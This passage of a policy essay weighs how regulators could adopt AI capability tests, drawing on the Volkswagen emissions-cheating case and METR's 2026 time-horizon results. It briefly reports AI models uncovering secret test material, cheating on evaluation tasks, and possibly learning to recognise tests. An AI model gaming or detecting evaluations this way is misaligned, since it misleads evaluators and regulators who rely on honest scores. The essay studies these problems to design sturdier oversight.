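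Held-back questions catch memorisation but not training on similar material. If every hidden question has the same form as the published ones, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. Practice on realistic hacking tasks may make the model better at real hacking, in which case the higher score is correct. The score is misleading if the model improves only on tasks in the test's format. To detect this, evaluators need to change the type of task as well as the questions.

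Secrecy is also hard to maintain. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withheld some and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the ones it had. Official status would increase the number of people who need access. If 20 organisations held the questions, and each independently had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 33%.

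Models can also uncover secret material themselves, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during METR's tests. An official set of secret test questions would have to be secure against the models it is meant to test.

Keeping test questions secret also makes results harder to reproduce, because outsiders can't check questions they can't see. OpenAI's audits of programming tests showed how many faults such checks can find. The European code suggests a compromise in which developers securely give the AI Office the data, code and methods behind their tests. A public body could likewise let a few independent specialists inspect the hidden questions in official tests for errors.

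### The precedent of car emissions

Car regulators have decades of experience with a test that the law specified in detail. In Europe, a car had to follow a fixed pattern of speeds on laboratory rollers. The urban part of the pattern dated from 1970, and the EU added a faster part in the early 1990s. The test took about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. Manufacturers knew in advance how fast the car would go at each second.

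The fixed pattern made cars easy to compare, but manufacturers learned to get the best results from it. They could legally test with a fully charged battery, favourable tyre pressures and a laboratory warmer than most European roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with records from everyday driving and found that real emissions were higher by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and 42% for those sold in 2015. Much of the improvement in the official figures over that period therefore did not occur on the road.

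Volkswagen went beyond legal preparation by installing software in its diesel cars that detected the American laboratory test from signs such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, so the cars met the limit in every official test but exceeded it in normal use.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by fitting three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another five to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit, so overly strict road tests could not fully explain the Volkswagens' results.

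After road tests exposed its cars' high emissions, Volkswagen first blamed technical causes and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the cars again and found that emissions were still too high. American regulators then forced the company to explain by making clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models otherwise, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 what it had done.

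From September 2017, Europe then required new types of car to pass a longer and more demanding laboratory test, as well as a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads. The rules for the road test set ranges for conditions such as speed and temperature but did not fix the route, so manufacturers could no longer prepare for an exact pattern. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, but regulators later tightened this.

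The EU also changed how it supervised the testers, since approving them in advance had not been enough without later checks on their work. Manufacturers could previously choose and pay an approved testing company, and seek approval in any EU country. Under rules that took effect in 2020, national authorities must check cars already on sale, and the European Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers.

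AI regulators could copy car regulators by using both a fixed test for comparison and a less predictable one for realism, but an AI test will be harder to maintain. Europe's laboratory test stayed in use for decades because cars changed slowly and the quantity of gas they emit has a clear physical meaning. AI models can become too capable for a test within a year, and experts still disagree about how to measure an ability like autonomy. A model can also learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to do this.

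### Four ways to adopt an outside test

The simplest way is to name a test and require every developer to use it. This makes it obvious when a developer leaves a result out, and it gives the most comparable results if the guidance also fixes the set-up. But the test stays in force until the agency changes the guidance, even if it has become too easy for current models or its questions have leaked. Faults may also emerge after the agency has committed to the test. When SWE-bench Pro turned out to be faulty, OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation with a blog post, but an agency that had put the test in a regulation would have needed a formal amendment.

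Guidance can also name a test but accept an equivalent. European product law often works this way. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, but it may prove compliance in another way. The AI Act allows the same for standards on general-purpose models. Accepting equivalents leaves room for better tests, but developers will tend to propose whichever alternative makes their model look best.

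The agency would therefore need a strict definition of "equivalent". It could require results from the same group of models on both tests, then use a method like the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 to put all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. An alternative would count as equivalent only if it placed models on the same side of the threshold as the named test did. Small developers might not be able to afford this, so most would use the named test.

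A more flexible arrangement is for the agency to put criteria in the guidance and keep a separate list of tests that meet them. The criteria could come largely from existing documents. A test would need to have tasks that resemble the harm, be hard enough to measure the next generation of models, include some unpublished questions and come with a record of its known faults. The agency could add or remove a test without rewriting the criteria.

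Each test on the list should have an expiry date, so that it drops off unless the agency renews it. Otherwise, an outdated test could stay on the list because nobody had time to review it. A test can also stop being useful before its expiry date, so the agency should remove it early if the best models approach the maximum score or someone leaks its questions. The agency would need a replacement ready, because an empty list would leave developers with nothing to run.

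Finally, an agency can approve evaluators and let them choose the tests. An evaluator can replace a saturated test immediately and use scenarios that the developer has never seen. It can also examine things that affect safety but that test scores don't measure, such as monitoring and staff decisions. But two approved evaluators may choose different tests, which again makes results hard to compare. This approach also depends more than the others on the evaluators' independence, which can suffer when companies choose and pay their own testers, as it has in the car industry.

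| Way of adopting tests | Saturation | Training to the test | Leaked questions | Too-early standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one test | The test stays until the guidance changes | Developers know exactly what to prepare for | One leak spoils the only official test | Highest risk |
| Name a test or allow an equivalent | A newer test can replace it | Developers can choose the test that suits them | Other tests remain available | Lower, but the named test still sets the standard |
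| Set criteria and keep a list | The agency removes the test | The agency can rotate tests | The agency replaces the leaked test | Mistakes are easier to correct |
| Approve evaluators | Evaluators switch tests themselves | Developers may not know the test in advance | Fewer people need the questions | Low for tests, but early evaluators may become entrenched |

Setting criteria and listing the tests that meet them is the best approach for tests that compare models, as long as the agency has staff to maintain the list. Approving evaluators is better for dangers that lack an established test, such as those from agents' behavior in groups. An agency can do both, and let approved evaluators run the listed tests so that developers don't need access to the hidden questions.

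The Software & Information Industry Association could object that even a flexible list would become rigid if other laws copied it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by referring to the agency's current list instead of copying the test names. Where the law requires them to cite a fixed edition, they could refer only to the criteria. But waiting until the science settles also has a drawback, because developers would keep choosing their own tests.

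### The four ways applied to METR's time horizon

Suppose that in January 2026 an agency had decided that any model with a 50% time horizon above 20 hours needed stronger protections. The threshold is invented, but METR's results that year show how each approach would have worked.

If the agency had named METR's expanded task set, within months its rule would have been unable to classify the models it was meant for, and this would have lasted more than six months. In May, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which did not show whether the model had crossed the 20-hour line. In June, Sol's horizon would have been below 20 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and well above it if they were left out. METR did not publish results from harder tasks until November, after OpenAI had released Astra.

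If the agency had allowed equivalents, OpenAI could have proposed its records of real research tasks. The 50% horizon implied by those records is nearly 20 times shorter than Astra's horizon on METR's tasks. The agency could not easily have compared the two measures by testing the same models on both, because OpenAI's tasks depend on its private code and systems.

If the agency had used criteria and a list, it would first have had to decide whether METR's test qualified. A rule that people must have attempted at least half of the longest tasks would have excluded it, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's questions to adjust the set-up and keeping the rest for the final score. This would have suited METR's test badly, because it would have left only six to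 nine long tasks for the final score, and a single success could have changed the success rate on them by 11 to 17 percentage points. The International Network says the right split depends on the case, and METR sensibly uses only a few tasks for this adjustment.

No better general test of autonomy existed, so rejecting METR's would have left the list empty. The agency could have accepted it for a limited purpose, such as deciding which models needed a closer look, and set it to expire in July. Evaluators would have had to report the version, the computing budget, the confidence interval, and how they scored cheating. The agency would then have removed the test in May, before it expired, and listed the harder tasks in November.

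An approved evaluator could have filled the gap with a judgement like the one METR made in June, that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That judgement didn't answer the agency's question about 20 hours, but it was more useful than a number METR did not trust. The arrangement would have needed a law guaranteeing access, because developers can refuse METR. It would also have needed other approved evaluators, so that it didn't depend on one nonprofit.

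The agency would also have to decide what to do about a model that is too capable for any test on the list to measure. The cautious choice is to treat the model as above the threshold until an approved evaluator finds good evidence that it isn't. Some developers would then have to add protections that their models did not need, but the opposite choice would exempt models from the rule when they were too capable for the tests.
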